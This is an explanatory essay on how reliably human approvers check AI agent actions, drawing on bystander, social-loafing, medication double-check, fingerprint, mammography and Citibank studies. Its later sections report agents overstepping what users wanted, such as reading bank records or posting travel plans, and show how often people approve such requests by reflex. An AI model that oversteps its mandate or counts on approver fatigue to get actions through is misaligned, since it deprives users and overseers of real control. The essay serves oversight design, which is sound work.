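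Li and Hai fitted their model to 174,384 votes by 28 language models on questions such as whether a program was correct. About four fifths of the improvement over majority voting came from setting the number of required approvals according to how much harm false approvals and false rejections do. The rest came from allowing for dependence between votes. The proportions could be different for people, but a company that has never estimated the harm from a false rejection should probably do that first.

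Sah and Stiglitz also leave incentives out of their model, so their approvers work as hard in a pair as they would alone. *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, by Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien, reports a laboratory experiment with such pairs, in which participants put in less effort when they clearly understood how to game the arrangement.

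## How checkers behave when they know someone else is checking

Two approvers whose errors are independent do worse than one person only if each misses more than about a third of the problems they would catch alone. Psychologists have measured how much less people do when they share a task, using several kinds of task. In the best-known experiment, the task is to go and get help in a medical emergency.

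### An emergency with other listeners

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each participant alone in a room, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings, including one of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, then choked and begged for help. Only one microphone was on at a time, so participants couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing.

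Darley and Latané varied how many other people each participant thought were listening. Of the 13 participants who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the man's microphone cut out. The rate fell to 62% among the 26 who thought one other person could hear, and to 31% among the 13 who thought four others could. Everyone in the first group eventually went for help, but more than a third of the last group never did.

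Many of the participants who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the man was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Participants who knew of other listeners said this hadn't affected what they did, but the results contradict them. An approver who says that a colleague's approval doesn't affect what they do may also be sincere but wrong.

Although each person was less likely to help in a larger group, the victim's chance of getting help stayed about the same. If listeners decide independently, two people who each have a 62% chance of helping give the victim an 86% chance of help, and five people with a 31% chance each give 84%, compared with 85% for a single listener. Larger groups would have helped more slowly, though. Darley and Latané calculated that a lone listener would have helped within 45 seconds about half the time, while no one in a group of five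 would have helped that soon. Delay matters less at an approval gate, because the action waits for approval.

Later reviews support the effect but suggest it is less dramatic. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average, a fairly modest amount. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew each other. Video of real violent emergencies also shows that bystanders in groups are far from passive, according to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

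Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, corrected an arithmetic error in an earlier review and found that victims can be safer with a group even though each member is less likely to help. When bystanders couldn't see or talk to each other, victims got help 89% of the time from a group and 82% of the time from a single person. The 89% is partly theoretical because most of these "groups" had only one real member, as in Darley and Latané's experiment, so the reviewers estimated what a whole group would have done. When bystanders could see each other, larger groups did not make victims safer.

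Stalder suggests that diffusion of responsibility may not be strong enough by itself to cancel the advantage of having more people. People who can see each other also take everyone's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A second approver may similarly take the first approver's "yes" as a sign that someone looked at the action and wasn't alarmed.

### Why an approver is not a bystander

Nobody asked the students on the intercom to look after the man with seizures, but a company does ask an approver to check an action, and being asked makes a difference. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, Moriarty (1975) staged thefts of a radio from an unattended blanket on a New York beach. People who had agreed to watch the owner's things were more likely to notice the theft, and those who noticed were more likely to stop it. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues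 (1988) staged a choking fit during a group task. Participants acting as group leader were quite likely to help, while subordinates generally did nothing.

Naming an approver should therefore prevent some of the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané found. But neither of these later experiments gave two people the same duty, as stacked approvals do.

Approvers also face a different difficulty from the students, who had all heard the seizure and only had to act on it. An approver has to click one button or the other, so the greater danger is social loafing, which can keep them from noticing the problem. Experiments in which two people check the same machine or images come closer to the approver's job.

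### Two people monitoring one machine

In *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), 144 students flew simulated flights, either alone or in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. An automated aid told them when something needed a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times, but the students could have caught all twelve errors by reading their gauges and map, which were always right. The pairs missed as many events as the students flying alone and followed the wrong instructions just as often.

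This doesn't prove that anyone loafed, because nobody recorded who looked at the gauges. Both crew members may have checked as much as they would have alone and trusted the aid too much. The co-pilots also had a stack of multiplication problems to solve.

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have since measured checking directly, using a simulated chemical plant. Participants order chemicals, which takes mental arithmetic, and open and close valves to change the coolant. They also monitor an automated system that diagnoses the state of the reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they have to click on two readings, so the software can count how often they check.

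In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave this job to 36 people, nearly all students. Half did everything alone. The others did the ordering and the coolant alone but shared the monitoring with a partner, and knew that only the pair's result would count. On average, solo participants fully verified 112 of 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner fully verified 85 each. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125.

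Two people who each checked as often as the solo participants, and chose what to check independently, would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have removed about half of the gain expected from a second person. Even the remaining half is uncertain, because with only about nine pairs, Cymek and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish the pairs' 125 from the solo participants' 112.

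*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), also by Cymek, reports two further experiments in which people monitored automation that sometimes failed. Participants who shared the monitoring, and expected nobody to assess them individually, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, the pairs did no better than individuals.

A loss of 25% may seem too small to cancel the benefit of a second person, since the threshold for independent approvers was about a third. That threshold applies to people who catch 70% of problems alone, and it is lower for better checkers. Suppose both members of a pair lose a quarter of their usual catches and their errors are independent:

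| Each person's catch rate alone | Each person's catch rate in a pair | The pair's combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 61% |
| 70% | 52.5% | 77% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 89% |

The pair of excellent checkers does slightly worse than either of them alone. Loafing is therefore most worrying for a company with very good approvers, because a second approval adds little even when the first approver stays careful, and a good approver who relaxes can miss much more. If the partners' judgments are not independent, a loss of 25% can cancel the gain for less able checkers too.

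### What individual feedback changes

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, some pairs expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. Each person in these pairs monitored about as well as someone working alone, and having two people helped. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had found a similar pattern with 46 participants in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. People who shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss a surprise failure, but the effect was smaller if they knew the software would track their individual performance and report it to them.

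Expecting feedback was enough to help, since the feedback itself came only after the work was over and so couldn't have taught anyone to monitor better. This fits a common explanation of social loafing, that people make less effort when nobody can tell their contribution from their partner's.

Approval systems already record who approved what, but the record is the same click on "approve" whether or not the approver checked carefully. The chemical-plant software recorded whether participants had opened the readings they needed. An approval tool could likewise record whether the approver opened the script that a command would run, though this wouldn't show whether the approver read it.

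### Checking one after the other

Stacked gates put approvers in sequence, and experiments on sequential checking are more encouraging. Cymek summarises the few that came before the 2024 mammogram study. In one from 1997, Conte and Jacobs had people check a document that someone else had already reviewed. The second readers spent less time and missed more errors, but only when the first reader was highly reliable.

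Bertović had people look for cracks and other flaws in images of a copper component. First inspectors who expected someone to check after them found as many flaws as people working alone. Second inspectors who were told that their partner was very experienced found as many flaws as those who were not. The supposed expert had found only 66% of the flaws, and the second inspectors could see that. People may be influenced more by the work they see from a colleague than by the colleague's reputation.

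In 2022, Cymek and Manzey studied sequential checking by having participants check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. In one experiment, the second checker couldn't see the first one's verdicts, and neither checker loafed. In the other, second checkers saw the verdicts of a partner who was almost always right. They verified fewer and fewer chemicals over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. They didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. The first checkers kept up their effort, and in both experiments pairs still found more defects than individuals.

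### Two inspectors and a simulated mammogram

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the side tasks. Participants searched noisy, mammogram-like images for the letter E and had to ignore similar-looking Fs. Each image was blurred except where participants moved a small window over it with the mouse, which let Cymek measure how much of the image they inspected and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E. A session lasted about an hour, and the frame around an image changed colour if a participant spent more than about nine seconds on it.

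In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first inspector in a pair, and 21 believed they were the second. Their computers weren't really connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. This version was *blinded*, meaning the second inspector didn't see the first one's marks. Participants knew that only the pair's combined result would count. People in the chemical plant had loafed under the same instruction.

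These participants showed no sign of loafing. Inspectors in pairs covered as much of each image as solo participants and took about as long. With groups of this size, Cymek could expect to detect only a large difference in effort, and so may have missed a small loss of care. But there was no sign of one in the detection rates either. These pairs, the same ones as in the earlier comparison with independent checkers, found 71% of the targets, against 40% for people working alone.

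In the second, nonblinded experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. For the first three quarters of the session, the marks showed every target correctly. In the last quarter the marks stopped, as if a reliable colleague had got tired, and the second inspectors had to find all nine remaining targets themselves.

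| | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) | False alarms in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspectors | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspectors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pairs, combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent clearly less time on each image than first inspectors. But they weren't significantly faster than people working alone, so the experiment didn't establish that they loafed. More of the gap came from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew a partner would see their marks. That difference also fell just short of significance.

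The pairs found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, nearly twice as many as people working alone and close to the 70% that blinded pairs found at the same stage. This figure is the most relevant to stacked gates because it includes what the second person catches after the first has missed something. But it comes from artificially combining the results of second inspectors who had spent most of the session behind a flawless partner with those of real first inspectors who found fewer than half of the targets. Second inspectors who had watched a partner miss that many might have searched harder.

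Second inspectors also raised only about a quarter as many false alarms as people working alone. If second approvers behave the same way, a second gate would block fewer sound actions than a calculation assuming equal false-alarm rates suggests. Cymek wants this result replicated before anyone relies on it.

Some of the second inspectors seem to have known that they were making less effort. When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, second inspectors gave an average answer of 5.2 out of 7 and first inspectors 6.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. Cymek takes this as a sign that people choose to check more quickly, so instructions or feedback might persuade them not to. Loafing can also go undetected in search times. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people who checked circuit boards that a robot had already inspected looked at nearly all of every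 board, but they found fewer of the defects the robot had missed than people working alone did.

### When people hold back

People seem to hold back when they think their effort won't change the result. In the chemical plant, one diligent person could verify almost every diagnosis, so a partner's checks were mostly duplicates. Each check also took time from two other jobs. The letters in the mammograms were so hard to find that everyone could contribute, and participants had nothing else to do. The largest drop among second checkers came in Cymek and Manzey's nonblinded experiment, which combined a nearly perfect partner with side tasks, but the pairs there still did better than single checkers.

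Side tasks may not explain the difference, because the experiments differed in other ways too. Cymek notes that nobody has yet compared the same sequential task with and without side tasks. Seeing a partner's results doesn't seem to be enough to cause loafing, since the copper inspectors saw a mediocre partner's results and kept working.

By this reasoning, people who approve agent actions are poorly placed to check them carefully. Requests interrupt their other work, most look easy enough for one person to judge, and the second approver can usually see that the first one approved.

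The second approver is also likely to overrate the first. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a first approver who approves everything unread passes on actions that are 99% harmless. Careful checking that stops seven out of every ten harmful actions raises that figure only to 99.7%. The second approver would need to examine hundreds of actions to notice the difference, and never sees the ones the first approver rejected, whereas second inspectors in the mammogram experiment saw their partner find things. The second approver may therefore credit the first for a low rate of harm that is due to the agent.

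Approvers differ from these participants in ways that could increase or reduce loafing. Most participants were students, who earned €15 or €20 for about an hour's work and usually didn't know their partner. An approver who could lose a job over a miss may take more care. But approvers do the work for months, and participants in the blinded experiment sped up from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds per image within an hour, with or without a partner. Cymek also suspects that people loaf more at work than in a laboratory, where they feel observed. Evidence from hospitals, where staff have double-checked medicines and X-rays for decades, is mixed.

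None of the experiments had three people check in sequence. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, which assumes that each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In his calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but with more people the crew's reliability falls and eventually drops below that of someone working alone. Cymek suggests that anyone who adds a third inspector should measure loafing again, because it may grow with team size.

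## What the second approver should see

In the laboratory, second checkers did less when they could see the verdicts of a partner who was almost always right. At work, the second person often hears the details behind the verdict too. Suppose a nurse has drawn up an injection for a child and asks a colleague to check it. If the nurse says, "This is Ana's 40 milligrams, so two millilitres", the colleague has little left to do but agree. That is a *primed check*, because the first person has shared information that may sway the second. In an *independent check*, the colleague would read the prescription, work out the volume, and only then look at the syringe.

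Either way, the hospital gets the same two signatures. The best evidence on what second checkers see comes from hospitals, banks, crime laboratories and cancer screening, so applying it to AI agents takes some guesswork.

### Double-checking medicines

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine, and note how each double-check happened. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the medicine given with the patients' records.

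The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always complied, but they did an independent check for only 36 doses, or 1%. Another 92.5% got a primed check, and the rest got an incomplete check or none.

These mandatory checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without one, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit is still possible. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

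The study shows how rarely people check independently when a rule requires only that two people be involved. However, 36 doses are far too few to show whether independent checks would have worked better.

For the other 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check (an odds ratio of 0.71, with a range of 0.54 to 0.95), and the errors tended to be less serious. But nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful people, or may be having a quiet shift, and would then have made fewer errors anyway. The result therefore doesn't establish that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones don't. Westbrook and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for other differences, but no model can correct for something the observers didn't record. The true benefit could also be larger than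 it looks, if nurses asked for help mainly with doses that were easy to get wrong.

The voluntary checks may also have been better. People who choose to ask for help often have a particular doubt, such as whether a decimal point is in the right place, and can tell the colleague where to look. If that explains the result, companies should make it easy for an unsure approver to ask for a second opinion, whether or not they also require one.

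Earlier research doesn't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third only measured how often nurses did the checks. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones, so most of this literature tests an unknown mixture of the two.

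Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checks and what makes them do more. Nurses skip them mostly for practical reasons: interruptions, time pressure, crowded medicine rooms, no second nurse nearby, and a feeling that the dose is low-risk. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Training, reminders and barcode systems raised compliance in some studies. But Zhao and colleagues point out that a record of a completed check doesn't show that anyone did it independently. They recommend that hospitals define "independent check", require it mainly in higher-risk situations, and provide enough staff to do it.

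### Three people with the same wrong belief

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent them more than $900 million of its own money, according to the legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

The trial court's findings explain how three people missed the error in the payment. About $894 million of the payment was loan principal, which should have stayed inside the bank. Staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields on one screen. The person who entered the payment filled in only one field, believing that was enough. The person who checked it and the person who gave final approval believed the same. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't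 show the amount. Since $7.8 million was supposed to leave, the warning looked normal.

Citibank's three approvers needed different information. Hiding the earlier approvals would probably not have prevented the mistake, because each approver would have looked at the screen alone, seen the field they expected, and approved. Everyone had $7.8 million in mind, so if the screen had included a line reading "$901.7 million will leave the bank", they could have noticed the mismatch without understanding the three fields.

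The mistake was also hard to undo. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial court let them keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, two years after the payment.

Citi made a much larger error in April 2024 but this time caught it quickly. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) reports that four payments totalling $280 had got stuck in the bank's system, and the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen filled in the amount with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. A third employee noticed something wrong with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later.

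The third employee could catch the error without being more careful than the other two, because they were looking at the transaction's effect rather than the form, and an extra $81 trillion is hard to overlook on a balance sheet. They may not have averted a disaster. Citi told Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, that it couldn't have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. We also can't tell from one case how often balances reveal an error that two checkers have missed, although an internal report listed ten recovered errors of $1 billion or more at Citi that year.

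Finding this mistake afterwards was also soon enough for Citi, because the money had moved only between its own accounts. When an agent is about to do something irreversible, the approvers need to see the effect before they decide, so software has to predict it.

### Blind verification of fingerprints

The Citibank approvers shared a misunderstanding. A second person can also make a mistake by trusting the first one's conclusion, a risk forensic scientists have studied in fingerprint work. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene with prints from a known person, and a second examiner verifies the result. In *blind verification*, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded.

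Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, estimated how much such a check could catch by comparing the decisions of examiners who had judged the same prints separately. No two examiners wrongly matched the same pair of prints, so a second opinion would have exposed every false match. Examiners more often made the opposite mistake of ruling out the person who had left the print. A second examiner would have contradicted 81% of these false exclusions and repeated the rest.

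These examiners wrongly ruled out the right person in 8.8% of comparisons overall, so they were about twice as likely as usual to make this mistake on a print that a colleague had already got wrong. Neither knew the other's answer, but some prints are simply hard. In the dependence equations, blind verification therefore falls between low and moderate dependence. It still works better than asking the same person to look again, since examiners repeated 30% of their own false exclusions when they saw them a second time, about seven months later.

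*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested what happens when examiners do know about earlier conclusions. The 109 participants made 42 false matches in the first part of the study. Pacheco and colleagues sent 17 of these to other participants for verification, and none of the verifiers agreed with the match. For another set of prints, verifiers saw two earlier conclusions and gave a third opinion. They endorsed only 3.5% of the false matches, which may be one or two cases.

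They also confirmed fewer of the correct matches, 73.0% compared with 94.2%. If they had been rubber-stamping, they would have confirmed more. One possible reason is that the two sets contained different prints, 37 in one and 25 in the other, and the first set may have been harder. Another is that examiners may suspect a problem when they hear that two colleagues have already decided and someone still wants a third opinion. This second explanation fits an earlier experiment, in which experts who received a famous examiner's conclusions gave fewer definite answers and made no more errors than usual, while novices given the same kind of prompt did tend to make mistakes. An approver who maintains the system might react like the experts, while someone from another team covering for a colleague on holiday might react like the novices.

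Participants in these experiments knew they were being tested. Results from real casework are less reassuring, at least for firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study, found that the odds of two examiners disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times larger when the second one worked blind. According to Scientific American, a prominent firearms examiner testified in 2023 that in over 50 years of practice they had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first.

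Nobody knows the right answer in a real case, so more disagreement doesn't show more accuracy. But a second examiner who never disagrees can't be catching any errors. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still lists the effect of such influences on fingerprint examiners as needing more research.

### Blinded second reading of mammograms

Breast cancer screening has much better data, because researchers can find out later which women had cancer. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram, and either can *recall* the woman for more tests. A recall resembles rejecting an agent's action. It can catch a real problem or be a false alarm that wastes time and causes worry.

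A second reader who works without seeing the first reader's decision does catch cancers that the first reader missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings, in which first readers found 616 cancers and second readers found another 82. The second check was again less efficient than the first. Second readers also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, or between six and seven for each extra cancer found, while first readers recalled fewer than four such women for each cancer they found.

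That study had no group of second readers who could see the first opinion. Two large comparisons had such a group, one in the south of the Netherlands and one in England. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) carried out the English comparison, using records of 1.1 million women. Their paper, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, also reports the Dutch results.

| | Netherlands: second reader saw the first opinion | Netherlands: blinded | England: second reader saw the first opinion | England: blinded |
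|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 75.5% | 83.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% |

In the Netherlands, blinding led readers to catch more cancers but also to raise more false alarms. For every 1,000 women, blinding resulted in about four more needless recalls and 0.6 fewer cancers found between screenings. In England, blinding was associated with slightly fewer false alarms and made no visible difference to the share of cancers caught.

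Much of the contrast probably comes from how each programme handled disagreements between readers. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader was worried about, and stacked gates follow the same rule. Blinding the Dutch readers produced more disagreements and therefore more recalls. In England, a third reader or a panel settled disagreements, so one reader's unnecessary request for a recall often went no further. When English second readers could see that the first had asked for a recall, they were more likely to do the same (74.7% compared with 69.8% when blinded, among women attending for the first time). This removed about one in seven of the disagreements over these women, and those cases generally went without a third opinion.

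One English result weakens the case for hiding earlier approvals. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recalled 2.3% of first-time attenders, whether or not the second could see the first's decision. English second readers copied decisions to recall but apparently didn't copy all-clears, and a second approver in a chain only ever sees approvals.

The Dutch results suggest that seeing the first opinion did make second readers miss cancers. The Dutch comparison is fairer than the English one because the Dutch programme switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month, while most English centres used only one. In England, even the first readers recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded. First readers had no earlier opinion to copy, so the centres must have differed in other ways. On balance, when either person can block an action, hiding the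 first decision probably catches somewhat more harm but also causes more false rejections. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* reports that the Dutch programme adopted blinded reading in 2015.

### What to put on the second approver's screen

Suppose someone asks an agent to remove old test accounts from a shop's customer database. The second approver sees the agent's summary, "Deletes inactive test accounts, low risk", and beside it, "Approved by Priya". Both prime the second approver to expect a safe request. To reject it, they would have to doubt both the agent's description and Priya's judgement, and nothing on the screen gives them a reason to doubt either.

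Now suppose the screen shows the original request, the command itself, and a database count of 31,206 accounts, of which 9,412 have placed an order. Test accounts don't place orders, so the approver can see the problem in seconds, without knowing the database language or being any more diligent than before.

Hospitals and banks suggest the following order:

| Information | When to show it | Reason |
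|---|---|---|
| The user's request, in the user's own words | From the start | The agent's paraphrase may already contain the misunderstanding |
| The raw change, including the contents of any script it runs | From the start | A summary can leave out the harmful part |
| The predicted effect, such as money leaving, records deleted or people receiving a message | From the start | It can expose a mistake that everyone shares about how the system works |
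| The agent's summary, reasons and risk rating | After the approver records a decision | They tell the approver what to find |
| The first approver's decision, name and comments | After the approver records a decision | The second approver may defer to them, especially if the first is senior |

The prediction of the action's effect should come from something other than the agent, such as a trial run on a copy of the data or a total from the payment system. If the agent supplies it, the approver is just reading more of the agent's summary. Some effects are hard to predict. Software can count the people who will receive an email, but it can't tell how many will take offence.

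When an action involves an important number, the tool could prompt the second approver to enter the figure they expect before it displays the predicted one. A Citibank approver who had typed "$7.8 million" and then seen "$901.7 million" would have had to explain the difference. The nurse who works out the volume before looking at the syringe does the same.

Raw changes can also be too long to read. An approver facing 3,000 changed lines and no summary may understand less than one who starts from the agent's description, and may give up. The company could have the agent split the change into smaller requests. If that isn't possible, it could show the summary but require the approver to open the parts that touch payments, passwords or customer data. The summary would still prime the second approver to some extent, but it would help them understand the change.

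### Hiding a decision that the queue gives away

In an ordinary chain, hiding the word "approved" achieves little, because a request reaches the second approver only after the first has approved it.

A company can avoid this by sending the request to both people at once and releasing the action only if both approve. This adds little work. In the earlier example, the first approver rejects about 57 of 1,000 actions a month, so the second approver would review all 1,000 instead of about 943. Decisions may also come faster, because the company waits for the slower of two people rather than for one after the other. Each approver may still relax because they know the other exists, though the second inspectors in the blinded laboratory experiment showed no sign of doing so.

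Software can hide the first approver's decision from the second better than a hospital ward can, because a nurse can't forget a dose that a colleague has just read out. The English screening system shows the word "Entered" where the first reader's opinion would be. Second readers could still look up that opinion in the paper notes, although Cooper and colleagues think few had the time.

Approvers of agent actions can get around this more easily by talking to each other. A message saying "Can you approve this one? I've been through it, it's fine" primes the second approver, so the check is no longer independent, and the approval tool will have no record of the message. A company could ask people to send such requests through the tool without comment, but it will be hard to stop colleagues who share an office from discussing them.

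### The case for letting the second approver see the first decision

Independent checks waste some effort. If the first approver has already phoned the supplier to confirm a new bank account, a second approver who doesn't know this may phone again or reject a valid payment.

Showing the first approver's reasons can also expose mistakes that an independent check would miss. Suppose the first approver allows a deletion and writes, "Fine, this is only the test database". The second approver may know that it's the live one. Without the comment, they might have approved too, assuming somebody had a good reason for the deletion. A bare "approved" wouldn't reveal the mistake, so a company that shows the first decision should show the reasons with it.

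*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from a Scottish screening service where second readers start out blinded but can choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, which suggests that some of them looked and deferred. Reassuringly, pairs of readers who agreed more didn't find fewer cancers. They also sent fewer cases to the third reader. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, a pair scoring 0.8 sent 36 fewer per 1,000 than a pair scoring 0.4. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as second readers who see the first opinion, because they would learn from it.

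The service had only 11 readers, and de Vries and colleagues couldn't tell who had looked at the first opinion in any given case. They also had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, where the Dutch comparison found some of the harm. Their study shows that a fairly open system can run for years without obvious trouble, but one small service is weak evidence that openness is safe.

A company can get much of the benefit of both arrangements by revealing the first decision after the second approver has recorded their own. The second approver then sees the colleague's comments and the agent's summary, and can change their mind. The tool should keep both answers and ask for a reason when someone switches from "reject" to "approve". Most objectors in Schikora's bribery experiment gave way to their partner, and an approver who learns that a respected colleague said yes may be inclined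 to do the same. A reason such as "Priya phoned the supplier" justifies the change. If the reason is "Priya approved it", the company should send the request to a third person, who sees neither decision.

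## How many requests an approver can judge with care

A clear screen helps only if the approver reads it. Requiring two approvals for every action roughly doubles the number of requests a company's approvers have to read between them. If they already have more than they can handle, adding a second approval may leave them too little attention to make even the first one worthwhile. Much of the evidence on this comes from people supervising AI agents, though nearly all of them worked alone.

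### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later reported 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless. The approvers in the earlier example catch 70% of harmful actions and still approve about 94% of all requests. Someone who rejected 6% of requests at random, without reading any, would have the same approval rate but catch only 6% of harmful actions.

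Harmful requests also seem to be rare. When Anthropic tested the software that now reviews actions in auto mode, it had only 52 real examples of Claude overstepping what a user wanted. Anthropic explains that there are few examples because Claude first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody then has to capture and label it. If almost every request is harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them.

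Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission requests by reflex, partly because users overall reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. The gap is some evidence of this, but people may also reject a plan because they'd prefer a different approach, while a request to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with.

A planted error is a better test. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

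The drop fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may always have clicked fastest. But testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness from the session can't explain most of the misses. They may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their own work. Developers at work may do better than these results suggest, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and Anthropic was making a case for replacing manual approval.

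If real approvers perform like these testers, a second approver would add little. Two people who each catch 17%, with independent misses, would together catch about 31%. Late in a session, they would together catch about 10%.

### Bad approvals without a long queue

People also approve bad actions when they have only a few requests to judge. The earlier figures from Ting Yan's overreach experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came from the 34 participants who judged every action. The full experiment, in August 2026, had 113 participants without software backgrounds, split into three groups. They all supervised the same 18 actions. Seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

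Yan compared three arrangements:

| Who decides | Participants | Average number of requests per person | Overreach let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves or rejects every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 60% |

In the second arrangement, the model sent each participant only ten requests, made up of all seven overreach actions and three actions that the task required. Participants should have rejected most of these requests, yet they approved 46% of the overreach. The difference from the 40% they approved with 18 requests could easily be chance, but the experiment gives no sign that cutting the number of requests to ten made people more careful.

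Participants in the third group set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant later asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach actions it asked about. Before the simulated day began, participants had also said how the assistant should handle some specific actions. In 56 cases, the assistant later asked about an overreach action that the participant had said it should never take, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

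Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Of the people who approved every action themselves, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't call for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group's figure falls from 40% to 32%. Only 21% let the assistant post about the trip. Participants also had no real money or data at stake, and Yan didn't ask them why they approved the actions. Trust in the assistant is another possible cause, and it could persist even when people have very few requests to review.

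### Getting used to the requests

A third of the 107 software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. People tend to overrate their own care, so the real figures may be worse. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for the study said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

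About 77% of them said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it fails when a harmful action looks routine.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same change in what reviewers do. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews only left comments. The average number of comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

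Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Approval of agents' work was also more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date. If better agents were the main reason, newcomers should also have approved more as the agents improved.

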